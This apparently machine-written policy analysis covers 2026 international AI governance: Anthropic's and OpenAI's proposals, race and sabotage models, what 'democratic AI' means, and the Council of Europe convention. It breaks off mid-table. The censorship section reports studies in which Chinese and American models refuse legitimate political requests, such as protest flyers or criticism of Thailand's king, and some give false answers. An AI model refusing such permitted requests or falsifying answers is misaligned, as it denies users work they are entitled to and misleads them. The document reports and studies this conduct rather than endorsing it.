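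The proposed body therefore became less powerful between June and September. The June version could help the world slow development, while the September version would write voluntary technical standards. An administration that rejects global governance could accept the September version more easily, and it could still help prepare for the June one.

CAISI's testing agreements with American developers make it a practical choice to run the work. But OpenAI also wants standards that favour no country, which is hard to reconcile with CAISI's task of advocating for US interests. The existing network of AI safety institutes has a British coordinator instead.

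### Anthropic's case for staying ahead

Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic in the US Senate, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap with the United States in AI. Anthropic has also described two scenarios for 2028. In one, democracies have a commanding lead in the quality, use and worldwide distribution of AI. In the other, China is competitive near the frontier because American policymakers failed to build on their lead or relaxed chip controls. To reach the first, Anthropic wants tighter controls on compute, faster AI adoption in democracies, and action against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

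On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, by co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research institute. According to Quartz (2026), they wanted a mechanism through which leading developers and governments could slow or temporarily pause frontier development together. The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) adds that the mechanism had to be verifiable. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that if only one company stopped, its rivals would race ahead. Anthropic compared its idea to arms control but gave few specifics, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*.

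*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the September call for a joint slowdown, combines the two positions and proposes three steps. The first is to admit outside evaluators, which Anthropic committed to do on its own. In the second, companies in democracies agree on shared standards and limits to the rate of progress. In the third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check compliance. Amodei does not think the steps have to happen strictly in that order.

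The American lead determines how far the second step can go. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) sets out the argument that American companies can slow down to work on safety only by the length of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more, those projects could pull ahead. Amodei expects that the Chinese projects would then take the alignment risks that American companies were avoiding, and that China might gain the means to dominate democracies militarily.

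Amodei's own figures suggest that the American lead does not allow much time. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes a November estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Using the whole lead for this work would usually give a year at most, the bottom of that range, and would leave the United States with no lead. To get the second year, it would have to widen the lead first or persuade China to slow down too.

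In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recommends seeking coordination with China on safety while keeping export controls. He calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states "must not" build powerful AI first. In June, Anthropic had wanted the world to have the option of a temporary pause.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risks very small will take many years of slower development. If so, a lead of several months is far too short, and an international agreement is probably necessary. Lifland would pause AI research and development immediately, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, Lifland would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing,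 which makes the American lead a fallback. Lifland and Amodei disagree mostly about how long the safety work will take, and nobody has a reliable estimate.

Other critics point to Anthropic's commercial interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but notes that Anthropic is currently winning and preparing to sell shares to the public. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) makes a similar point about the June statement, which came days after Anthropic reportedly filed for a stock market listing. Although these interests do not make the argument wrong, they are a good reason not to let a company decide how large the American lead is, since under Amodei's rule that estimate determines how much the company has to slow down.

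*'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal within a day. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, had publicly opposed slowing down two days earlier. Neither the US nor the Chinese government took up the idea that weekend.

### Pax Silica and WAICO

The US government has put more effort into supply chains than into common safety rules. Tanner and colleagues report that ten new partners joined Pax Silica, the US supply-chain initiative, at its second summit on 25 and 26 June 2026, bringing the total to 24 signatories. They include the EU, Germany, the Netherlands, Argentina and Kazakhstan. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. At the summit, the United States and 34 other countries also signed a joint statement supporting a "pro-growth" approach to AI.

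The nonbinding declaration comes with some money. In July the State Department invited bids for three projects worth between $1 million and $50 million each. The planned system would verify where chips, AI equipment and critical minerals come from and speed them through customs. It would start with Panama's ports and could later spread to other members. A shared record of where chips go might one day help inspectors, but its present purpose is to move goods faster.

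Pax Silica supports American leadership in capability by making the inputs to frontier AI more secure. Members are not asked to test models or slow AI development. A government that joins has agreed to cooperate with the United States on supply but has not accepted American leadership on AI safety.

Xi Jinping promoted WAICO, China's bid to lead in AI rule-making, at the 2025 summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The United States did not attend the leaders' sessions. China's foreign ministry initially gave WAICO three aims: cooperation on innovation, development that includes poorer countries, and coordinated governance. Chinese officials have since presented it mainly as a platform for cooperation on innovation. The aims do not specify how members will make decisions, or whether China, as the host, will have more influence than the others. A government considering membership should check the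 charter for voting rules, control of the budget and the appointment of senior staff, because these will determine how much influence each member has over the organization's work.

The 29 signatories had reasons to want what WAICO offers. The organisers of the UN Global Dialogue received more than 1,500 written submissions during its preparations. Tanner and colleagues note that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. An organisation that promises help with AI will therefore appeal to many governments more than one that mainly offers rules for companies they do not have. This gives China an advantage, and an American-led safety forum would have to offer comparable help. But WAICO has no authority over the American companies, and its three aims do not commit Chinese developers to any particular test.

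### A model of the race

*Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is a formal counterpart to Amodei's reasoning about the lead. It models teams that compete to build the first transformative AI and can go faster by taking fewer precautions. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the set-up.

Each team has a capability, which measures how quickly it could finish if it took no precautions. It chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster if the team wins. Safety slows the team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins.

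A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

If two teams know everything about each other and Δ is the leader's advantage in capability, the leader's safety level can be derived in four steps.

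1. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. If the rival lets the leader win, the rival can expect a payoff of s(1 − e), the chance of a safe outcome times what that outcome is worth to it.
2. To win instead, the rival has to make up the gap Δ by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff is then also just below s − Δ, because it values a safe victory at 1.
3. The rival gains by cutting safety if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e). That simplifies to es > Δ, or s > Δ/e.
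4. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it stops at Δ/e. Safety cannot exceed 1, which gives s = min(1, Δ/e).

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader can keep a safety level of 0.3. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.6. The rival would then have to cut its own safety to 0.3 to win, which would give it an expected payoff of 0.3. It can expect the same payoff, half of 0.6, by losing. If the leader tried to keep a safety level of 0.8, the rival could win with a level of almost 0.5 but could expect only 0.4 from losing, so it would cut its safety to win.

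| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0% |

In the formula, doubling the lead has the same effect as halving the enmity. With no lead and any enmity at all, the leader in the model takes no precautions. This supports Amodei's claim in an interview with ChinaTalk that if the United States and China are level, almost nothing will stop either from pressing ahead. The percentages are not forecasts, since nobody knows how many months a lead of 0.3 represents.

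### What the model leaves out

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman treat the lead and the enmity as fixed, but governments try to change the lead and may change the enmity in the process. Suppose the United States starts with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, which allows a safety level of 0.6. It then tightens chip controls. Its lead grows to 0.4, but China's hostile reaction raises enmity to 0.8. Safety falls to 0.5 despite the larger lead.

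No one has measured whether chip controls increase hostility, but their supporters present them as a way to stay ahead of an adversary. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) quotes its chairman, John Moolenaar, who said that the rule would help protect "America's lead in the AI race" and called China America's "foremost enemy". A government that believes it faces an enemy understandably wants to widen its lead, but a safety argument for doing so has to show that the lead grows proportionally more than the hostility.

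The race also has more than two competitors. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, some of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most will never come near the frontier, but a leader has to watch its closest rival, and for an American company that is usually another American company. Amodei puts the leading American developers only a few months apart. A long national lead over China does not help a company that fears losing customers to a domestic competitor. This is the best argument for the second step of Amodei's plan, coordination among companies in democracies, because without it no single company can use the national lead to work on safety.

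The score in the model also treats the lead as one number. Bauschard asks what a country would be leading in. The United States might have the best model at mathematics while China has more AI in its factories and hospitals. A lead matters strategically if one side can do something that the other cannot counter, and a lead on a benchmark may disappear with the next release. The first to finish also may not win everything. According to the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the belief that whoever first reaches artificial general intelligence will win is one of the ideas behind the US–China contest. If second place is better than that belief suggests, enmity is lower and both sides have less reason to cut safety.

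In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) questions whether safety slows development as much as the model assumes. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months, and a steadier pace might avoid such delays. Parrack also thinks the American lead should be measured in compute, where it is about nine to one, rather than in research, where it is a few months.

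Suppose the United States has nine units of compute and China has one, and each runs a single AI research programme that uses half a unit. The United States then has 8.5 units left to run AI systems, 17 times as much as China. If four American companies each matched China's research programme, the ratio would be 14. The argument does not depend heavily on the exact figure for total compute. Even at five to one, the ratio that the UN's estimate implies, a single American programme would leave the United States with nine times as much compute as China for running AI systems.

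This approach depends on the United States keeping its advantage. Parrack considers what would happen if China pooled its compute while American companies stayed divided, or if export controls failed. China could also steal a finished model, and Parrack calls the American lead illusory as long as that is possible. The risk of theft is a reason to slow down, because American companies need time to improve their security, and building a model sooner does not help the United States if China then steals it. It is also a better reason than most for a government that cares more about its rival than about alignment.

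Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that danger in the model rises as teams learn more about their own capability and their rivals'. In one example, two teams have an enmity of 1, and each is equally likely to have any capability between 0 and 1. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, each does best with a safety level of 0.5. If both know everything, the leader's safety equals its lead, which averages a third. A team that knows the race is close knows that a small cut in safety will decide it, whereas without any information it would be giving up safety for an uncertain gain.

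A coordination body that published precise rankings of the leading developers might therefore make a close race worse. The result does not apply in the same way to inspection, because inspectors look at precautions as well as capability. If two teams could confirm each other's precautions, they could agree on a minimum and keep to it. Teams in the model have no way to make such a promise. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that secrecy, which racing encourages, also makes public debate about the risks harder.

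### When the rival can sabotage the leader

In the race model, a rival can only speed up or lose. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang add a third option, attacking the leading project. They argue that a state close to building superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, threatens its rivals. If it keeps control of the system, it may be able to dominate them, and if it loses control, they may suffer from the disaster too. The rivals therefore have reason to stop the project before it is finished.

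Rival states could also sabotage the project. They could spy on it, recruit insiders, corrupt a training run, attack the power supply or, in the extreme case, bomb the data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect that states that understand this will not openly bid for dominance. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

On this view, a longer lead brings danger as well as time, which counts against Amodei's argument. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report which warned that if China believed American companies were close to artificial general intelligence, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests elsewhere or disrupt the AI projects themselves. China might see an overwhelming American lead as a sign that it had little time left to act. This forecast of Chinese leaders' thinking may be wrong, but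 a plan that depends on the lead has to allow for it.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak in several ways, though. Recursive self-improvement takes place inside a company and may look like ordinary research from outside, so it is harder to recognise than a missile launch. A rival could strike because of a false alarm, or fail to notice the moment that mattered. An attack may also only delay the leader, since developers can keep copies of a model in several places. And bombing an American data centre could start a war with the United States, so Chinese leaders might well prefer to accept second place in AI. A threat to attack restrains the leader less when the rival would gain little by carrying it out.

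Better protection for data centres would help defend a lead by making sabotage harder. But a rival that sees the protection going up may conclude that it has to act soon or not at all. A government might reduce this risk by explaining its security measures and offering some form of inspection while the systems are still far from dangerous and the rival has less reason for alarm.

A country may also have reasons not to race even if it expects no attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the assumption, made by those who favour racing, that countries face a prisoner's dilemma in which racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. It argues that racing raises the risk of disaster for the racer too, that the prize may be smaller than people think, and that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race. If an opponent would otherwise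 have held back, racing creates the threat it was meant to counter. The argument is weaker if the opponent will race anyway, so its strength depends heavily on China's intentions. American companies know less about those intentions than they sometimes suggest in their essays.

Amodei would presumably reply that parity is worse. In the race model, it is, as long as the rival's only options are to speed up or lose. Once sabotage is possible, the safest position for the United States may be a modest lead that China can tolerate. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not agree to slow down if doing so leaves it permanently in second place. An American lead could still help persuade China to negotiate, as Lehane suggested in May. But the United States would have to be willing to give up some of that lead in the negotiations, or at least stop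 extending it.

### Whether partners can rely on the leader

Altman's forum would give smaller countries access to advanced AI in return for following its rules. Whether the leading country would keep that promise is a more immediate concern for them than superintelligence, and the US government gave them some evidence about this in June 2026.

On 12 June a Commerce Department order restricting foreign access led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its two most advanced models. The withdrawal lasted until 1 July, twenty days by Parekh's count, after which the government restricted access to OpenAI's models too. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI agreed to release its GPT-5.6 models first to a group of government-approved partners. Altman's article proposing an American-led forum appeared on 1 July, the day Anthropic's withdrawal ended.

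For partner countries, the important point is that the US government could cut off foreign customers under its own export rules, without any other state's consent, even though Anthropic wanted to sell its models and those customers wanted to use them. A hospital or ministry that had built its work around one of the models would have had to find a replacement within days. Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution called the order an embargo and argued that it damaged the administration's hopes of exporting American AI.

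The twenty-day interruption shows that the United States government has the legal power to cut off access to a model and is willing to use it against a leading American company. OpenAI, or any other developer, can therefore keep a promise of access only if the government permits it. The government's action can be partly defended, because the leader of an international safety regime should be able to withdraw a dangerous model quickly. The interruption was also short, and access returned. This one episode is weak evidence of how the United States would treat the members of a forum that it had founded and whose rules it had accepted.

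If the United States leads a forum that offers access, the founding agreement should bind the US government as well as the companies. It could require notice before access is withdrawn and an explanation to the other members. Emergencies could be exempt, but the exemption would expire unless the other members agreed to extend it. Members might also ask for a guaranteed minimum service for hospitals and other essential users, or for the right to keep a copy of an older model on their own computers, where no later order could switch it off. The US government would probably resist the request for copies most, because a copy abroad is easier to steal.

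China's partners would need similar guarantees, because China hosts WAICO and could withhold any technology it supplies. In either case, a government can reduce its dependence by using models from more than one country, although that costs more and requires people who can run them.

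## Testing claims about democratic values

A government choosing between American and Chinese AI will probably hear that one is democratic and the other authoritarian. People who argue for a policy, an ally or a leader on that ground are using the democratic-values framing. In proposals since 2024, this framing has determined who should receive advanced chips and who might join a standards forum. Whether it should have that much influence depends partly on what "democratic AI" means, and people have used the phrase in at least four ways.

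### Four meanings of "democratic AI"

In the most literal sense, "democratic values" means that elected governments make the rules for AI and voters can replace the people who made those rules. One can check a claim of this kind by asking who has the final say over releasing a powerful model.

"Democratic" can also describe how a system behaves. A chatbot would qualify if it respected its users' rights and criticised the rulers of one country as readily as those of another. Researchers can test the second condition by asking the chatbot to criticise the rulers of different countries.

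In arguments about China, "democratic AI" usually means AI from democratic states, and it succeeds if those states stay ahead. By this definition, a model counts as democratic if its developer is from a democratic state, whatever the model does.

To "democratise" AI normally means to spread it, through free models, cheap computing power or help for countries that have little of either.

One model can meet one of these standards and fail another. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, let anyone download its R1 model, which did more for wide access than most American developers were doing. But its models refuse many questions about Chinese politics. Similarly, an elected parliament could vote for mass surveillance. A company can benefit from this ambiguity by defending democratic AI in a sense that nearly everyone accepts, then asking for something that follows only from another sense.

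### What the companies asked for

Sam Altman argued in the Washington Post on 25 July 2024 that there was "no third option" besides a world in which the United States and its allies spread AI's benefits and one in which authoritarian states used it to entrench their power, according to Ma's *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’* (2024). His argument is mostly about victory, with wide access as the reward. Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024) reports that he wanted a "U.S.-led global coalition". He suggested that the coalition could borrow from ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet addresses, in setting norms for AI.

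In October 2024 Dario Amodei of Anthropic described a similar coalition, which he called an "entente". Max Tegmark's critical essay *The Hopium Wars* (2024) quotes the plan at length. Democracies would secure their supply chains, develop AI quickly and keep chips from their adversaries. They would use AI to gain military superiority and share its benefits with countries that supported their strategy. As more countries accepted this bargain, the remaining adversaries would become isolated and eventually find it better to accept it too. According to *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, Amodei wanted democracies to "set the terms by which powerful AI is brought into the world".

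OpenAI defined the phrase on 13 March 2025, when it sent the White House its suggestions for a national AI plan. Lehane (2025) listed three democratic principles: a free market, freedom for developers and users who follow common-sense safety standards, and no use of AI by governments to amass power, control their citizens or coerce other states. The third would rule out much of what people fear from authoritarian AI. But the list puts the free market first and omits elections, courts and a free press.

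Three months later, OpenAI published a paper for Europe, *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025). Lehane's opening letter called on the EU to be ambitious about its planned "gigafactories", large centres for AI computing. Most of the ideas that follow, however, are for the United States. They include a reserve of computing power modelled on the national oil reserve, and zones where developers could get permits faster. OpenAI again mentioned wide access, saying that partnerships with universities and start-ups would "democratize access to AI" near its data centres.

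By 2 June 2026 the emphasis had moved to elected government. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argued that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", should determine the rules and the pace of AI development. It proposed that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before release, and that Congress make these evaluations mandatory once the agency had enough staff and expertise.

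| Date and author | Export controls | Infrastructure | US state laws | Place for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024, Altman | Rules for AI exports and foreign investment | Many more data centres and power plants | No main request | A rival that must not win |
| October 2024, Amodei | Keep chips and chipmaking tools from adversaries | Rapid growth in AI development | No main request | Adversaries could share the benefits if they stopped competing |
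| March 2025, OpenAI | Three tiers of countries | Tax credits, loans and faster permits | Federal override of state rules on frontier model security | In the bottom tier, without access |
| June 2025, OpenAI | No main request | A compute reserve and economic zones | No main request | A rival with an "autocratic version" of AI |
| June 2026, OpenAI | Stronger controls with fewer loopholes | More compute and energy | Federal override, using three states' laws as the starting point | Outside the "democratic nations" that should cooperate |

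OpenAI's position changed most on what it would accept for itself. In March 2025 it wanted a "purely voluntary" partnership with the federal government that would give participating companies liability protection. In June 2026 it supported compulsory evaluations and audits and opposed blanket liability protection. It still wanted federal rules to replace state ones, but by then it was willing to build on laws from California, New York and Illinois.

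OpenAI's position on China has been less steady. The 2025 submission would have barred China from American AI altogether. In May 2026, Claims Journal reported that Lehane thought China could potentially take part in a global body. A month later, after the G7 lunch at Évian, he described a forum for "the different democratic countries" (Semafor, *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models*, 2026). In July, he wrote of a "US-led democratic AI stack", meaning the whole set of technologies from chips to applications (Lehane, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, 2026). In September, he asked for compatible international standards on when AI development should slow or stop (Lehane, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, 2026). Such standards would be of limited use if China did not take part.

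### The danger of AI-enabled autocracy

The best argument for the framing is that powerful AI could make a dictatorship much harder to remove. Rulers have always needed people to watch the population and, if necessary, use force against it, and those people sometimes refuse. AI could do much of this work. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei sees the Chinese Communist Party as the main concern because China has both an authoritarian government and companies near the frontier.

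Amodei considers two reasons the danger might be smaller. The first is that nuclear weapons would still deter conquest. He is not certain of this, because AI might find hidden submarines, and because surveillance and propaganda might bring a country under control without a clear moment to threaten a nuclear response. The second is that defences will improve along with attacks. He replies that they will do so only for countries with comparably powerful AI, and that recursive self-improvement could turn a small lead into one that nobody can close. Even a balance of power between countries would not help people inside an autocracy, who would have no powerful AI of their own with which to resist.

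Amodei worries about democracies for the same reasons. An American agency could record conversations in public places, probably without violating the constitution, and have AI transcribe them all to assess each citizen's loyalties. He would allow democracies to use AI for defence except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries, and he rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely. He also sees AI companies, including his own, as possible threats.

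This position is more careful than the entente of 2024, and more useful to a coordination body because it identifies particular abuses that a rule could prohibit in every country. It does not establish that being elected will keep a government from committing them.

### Measured censorship in AI models

China's AI rules make political control explicit. Generative AI services must uphold "core socialist values". Providers whose services could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before launch. By November 2025, 611 services had registered, according to CEIAS, a research institute that studies Asia.

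Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones. Most of the models dated from 2023, but one from DeepSeek and one from OpenAI dated from 2025. The questions came from events that China had censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. The researchers asked each model every question 100 times in each language, in separate conversations, which gave 14,500 answers per model per language.

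In Chinese, BaiChuan's model refused about 60% of the time, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. Some of the Chinese models' answers were false. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

Pan and Xu then considered explanations other than Chinese regulation. If the refusals came only from training on censored Chinese text, the models should refuse much more often in Chinese than in English. They did refuse more in Chinese, but the gap between the languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. If Chinese developers had built weaker or more cautious products, that second gap should also appear on milder subjects, but it shrank considerably on 30 less sensitive questions. ChatGLM, which refused least, was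 released before the Chinese rules took effect in August 2023. However, university researchers helped develop it, which might also explain why it refused less. The study cannot prove that the rules caused the refusals, but they are the most likely explanation for its results.

A more precise test holds the request constant and changes only the country. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran this test on ten models in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse to help with a political activity in China than with the same activity abroad or in a fictional place. They were also more likely to refuse requests to organise people than requests to express an opinion, even when the gathering was peaceful and supported the government. This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors often allowed criticism but removed posts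 that might lead people to gather in public.

Liu and colleagues also found the difference in models that anyone can download. A ministry that runs a Chinese model on its own computers, so that no foreign government can switch it off, may therefore still import some of China's political restrictions. But overall comparisons of Chinese and American models depended on which models the researchers included, so a single refusal rate for "Chinese AI" is not very informative.

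American models do not treat all governments alike either. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested eight American models and two from DeepSeek for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). It asked them for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these, including China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The models refused 34% of the requests about those five and 14% of the requests about the others, which included Japan, Chile and the United States. Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, refused a request sent from Australia to criticise Thailand's king, citing the Thai law against insulting the monarchy.

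The two DeepSeek models cannot plausibly explain this gap. Each model received about the same number of requests, so they could explain all of it only if they had refused every request about the five restrictive countries and none about the others. The cause is harder to identify. Some refusals mentioned concern for protesters' safety, but a model's stated reason for refusing is poor evidence of the actual reason. When the Board asked for opinions rather than flyers and poems, it found no significant difference in refusals between the two groups of countries.

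The two studies used different questions, so their percentages are not comparable. Pan and Xu's results support the claim that Chinese models censor Chinese politics much more than American ones do, but they do not show that an American model is a safe choice for a Thai journalist. A coordination body concerned about political censorship could apply Liu and colleagues' method to every developer by sending matched requests that differ only in the country and publishing the difference in refusals. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) give another reason to test models individually. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, they had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and found ideological differences among American models as well as between regions.

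### How the framing can mislead

Tegmark objects that the entente leads to a race in which both sides lose. He expects developers to build AI that matches people at nearly all mental work before anyone knows how to control it, so the winner would gain nothing. He would prefer each country to set safety standards for its own sake, as countries do for medicines, and hold back any system that its developer cannot show to be controllable. The United States and China could later align their rules without sharing any values beyond a wish to stay in control of their own technology.

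The crux, as a comment below Tegmark's essay points out, is whether lasting autocracy or loss of control over AI is the greater danger. To use invented numbers, if racing cut the chance of lasting autocracy from 30% to 15% but raised the chance of losing control from 10% to 20%, it would reduce the total risk from 40% to 35%, assuming the two outcomes are equally bad and cannot both happen. If it instead raised the chance of losing control to 30%, the total would be 45%, and racing would be the worse choice. Nobody has reliable estimates, and a slogan about democratic AI hides the need for them because it mentions only one of the two dangers.

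The framing can also protect companies from regulation. In the March 2025 submission, Lehane complained of 781 AI-related bills in American states and argued that such laws helped China because they were easier to enforce against American companies. He also asked the government to preserve developers' ability to train on copyrighted work, writing that without it "America loses, as does the success of democratic AI". Copyright limits on training have little to do with elections or censorship, so the request concerns democratic AI only if the phrase means America winning.

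There are good practical arguments for a single national rule, since developers would face fewer conflicting duties and federal experts have access to classified information. But state legislatures, like Congress, are elected, so replacing a California law with a federal one makes AI more democratic only if the federal law gives the public at least as much control.

On that point, OpenAI's 2026 blueprint is weaker than its title suggests. CAISI could test a model and recommend changes but could not block its release, and a developer could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. The company would still make the final decision, although OpenAI argues in the same document that such decisions belong to democratic government. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, warned in June 2026 that Congress could abolish state laws quickly, while methods for measuring the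 risks would take years to develop, so there might be a period when neither state nor federal rules worked. The institute contrasts the blueprint with Anthropic's framework, published eight days later, under which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

In September 2026 OpenAI endorsed four more Californian bills, including some it had earlier declined to support, and asked Congress for mandatory national rules. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that the company uses democratic language only to avoid regulation. Lehane wrote that a serious framework should reduce the concentration of power, and supporters of such a framework can hold OpenAI to that statement.

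The most important objection for an international body is exclusion. If a Chinese company came close to recursive self-improvement, an agreement among democracies would give them no right to inspect it. The magazine Current Affairs called Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic". His plan of September 2026 does end with an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments, so the entente need not rule out negotiation. But the framing may make a later agreement harder to reach, because a government that has read about plans to isolate it will be suspicious when the same people propose a joint slowdown. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, this suspicion would appear as higher enmity.

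### China's reply and views from the Global South

China's government has responded with values of its own. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan, published in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, has 13 points and calls on countries to respect national sovereignty, keep AI safe and controllable, and share its benefits fairly. The plan makes the UN the main channel for cooperation. It supports open-source AI and helping developing countries with infrastructure and training, and it covers risk assessment and common technical standards. Countries can take part whatever their form of government. China had made this point more directly in October 2023, when its Global AI Governance Initiative opposed drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to hold back other countries' AI.

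Much of the plan is democratic in the sense of giving wide access to AI. It also serves China's interests, since exclusive groups keep advanced chips from Chinese companies. Sovereignty would let each state decide what AI may say to its citizens, which would make the refusals that Pan and Xu measured a matter for China alone. The plan is not binding and creates no inspectors, but it is still an effective reply to the democratic-values framing because governments can accept it without passing a political test.

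Many governments in Asia, Africa and Latin America have reason to prefer that offer, and some are democracies. In July 2025, Brazil and India joined China and Russia in a statement by the BRICS group of emerging economies that put the UN at the centre of AI governance and stressed the needs of developing countries. India also made "Democratizing AI Resources", meaning access to computing power, data and models, a theme of the AI summit it hosted in New Delhi in February 2026. For governments without data centres, such access is a more practical concern than which superpower's companies are ahead.

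These governments do not all want the same thing, but few have rejected human rights as a basis for AI rules. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a US resolution, without a vote, that called for respect for human rights throughout the life of AI systems. More than 120 countries co-sponsored it, including China. The resolution isn't binding, and co-sponsoring it did not change how Chinese models answer questions about Liu Xiaobo. But a text about rights can attract governments of every kind if it sets out what they should do without addressing their political systems.

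### The Council of Europe convention

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law is a treaty that turns these values into legal duties. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened it for signature on 5 September 2024. The ten signatories that day included the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU, Israel and Norway. They also included Georgia and Moldova, which the American organisation Freedom House rated partly free at the time.

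Parties to the convention must ensure that public authorities use AI in ways that are consistent with human rights and do not undermine elections, courts or the separation of powers. They must also assess the risks of AI systems and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. People whose rights a system significantly affects should have enough information to challenge the result and somewhere to complain. Each party reports to a conference of all the parties, which has no inspectors and cannot impose fines.

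The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The ratifications, which the Council's treaty office lists, are therefore a better guide to the convention's strength than the longer list of signatures. The United States signed under President Biden, and any further step depends on the Trump administration, which opposes global governance of AI.

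The exemptions matter even for states that ratify:

- National defence is outside the convention altogether.
- A party need not apply it to activities that protect national security, although those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions.
- Research and development is exempt until a system is available for use, unless testing it could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
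- For private companies, a party can choose between applying the convention's duties directly and taking other measures to address the risks.

The convention's national security exemption covers much of the surveillance that Amodei fears from democratic governments. Its research exemption leaves out most of what a coordination body for frontier AI would want to see, because recursive self-improvement would happen inside a company before any release. The convention also sets no compute or capability thresholds. It is a reasonable basis for rules about how governments use AI on people, but it was not designed to slow a race to develop AI.

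The convention's approach to membership is more useful to someone designing a coordination body. States outside the Council of Europe that helped write the text can join. A country that took no part in the negotiations needs an invitation and the consent of every existing party. Members must accept duties that apply as much to long-established democracies as to new ones, but they don't have to meet a minimum score for democracy.

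### Do democratic values decide who joins?

If democratic values determined membership, an independent index of democracy should predict it. This test uses the 2025 edition of *Freedom in the World*, in which Freedom House answers 25 questions about political rights and civil liberties in each country and rates it free, partly free or not free. Only countries rated free pass. The ratings describe 2024, but few countries change category from one year to the next.

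The table covers 14 of the states in Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative, and all nine states in the network of AI safety institutes. The EU belongs to both, but Freedom House does not rate it as a single country.

| Rating | Pax Silica (14 states) | Network of AI safety institutes (9 states) |
|---|---|---|
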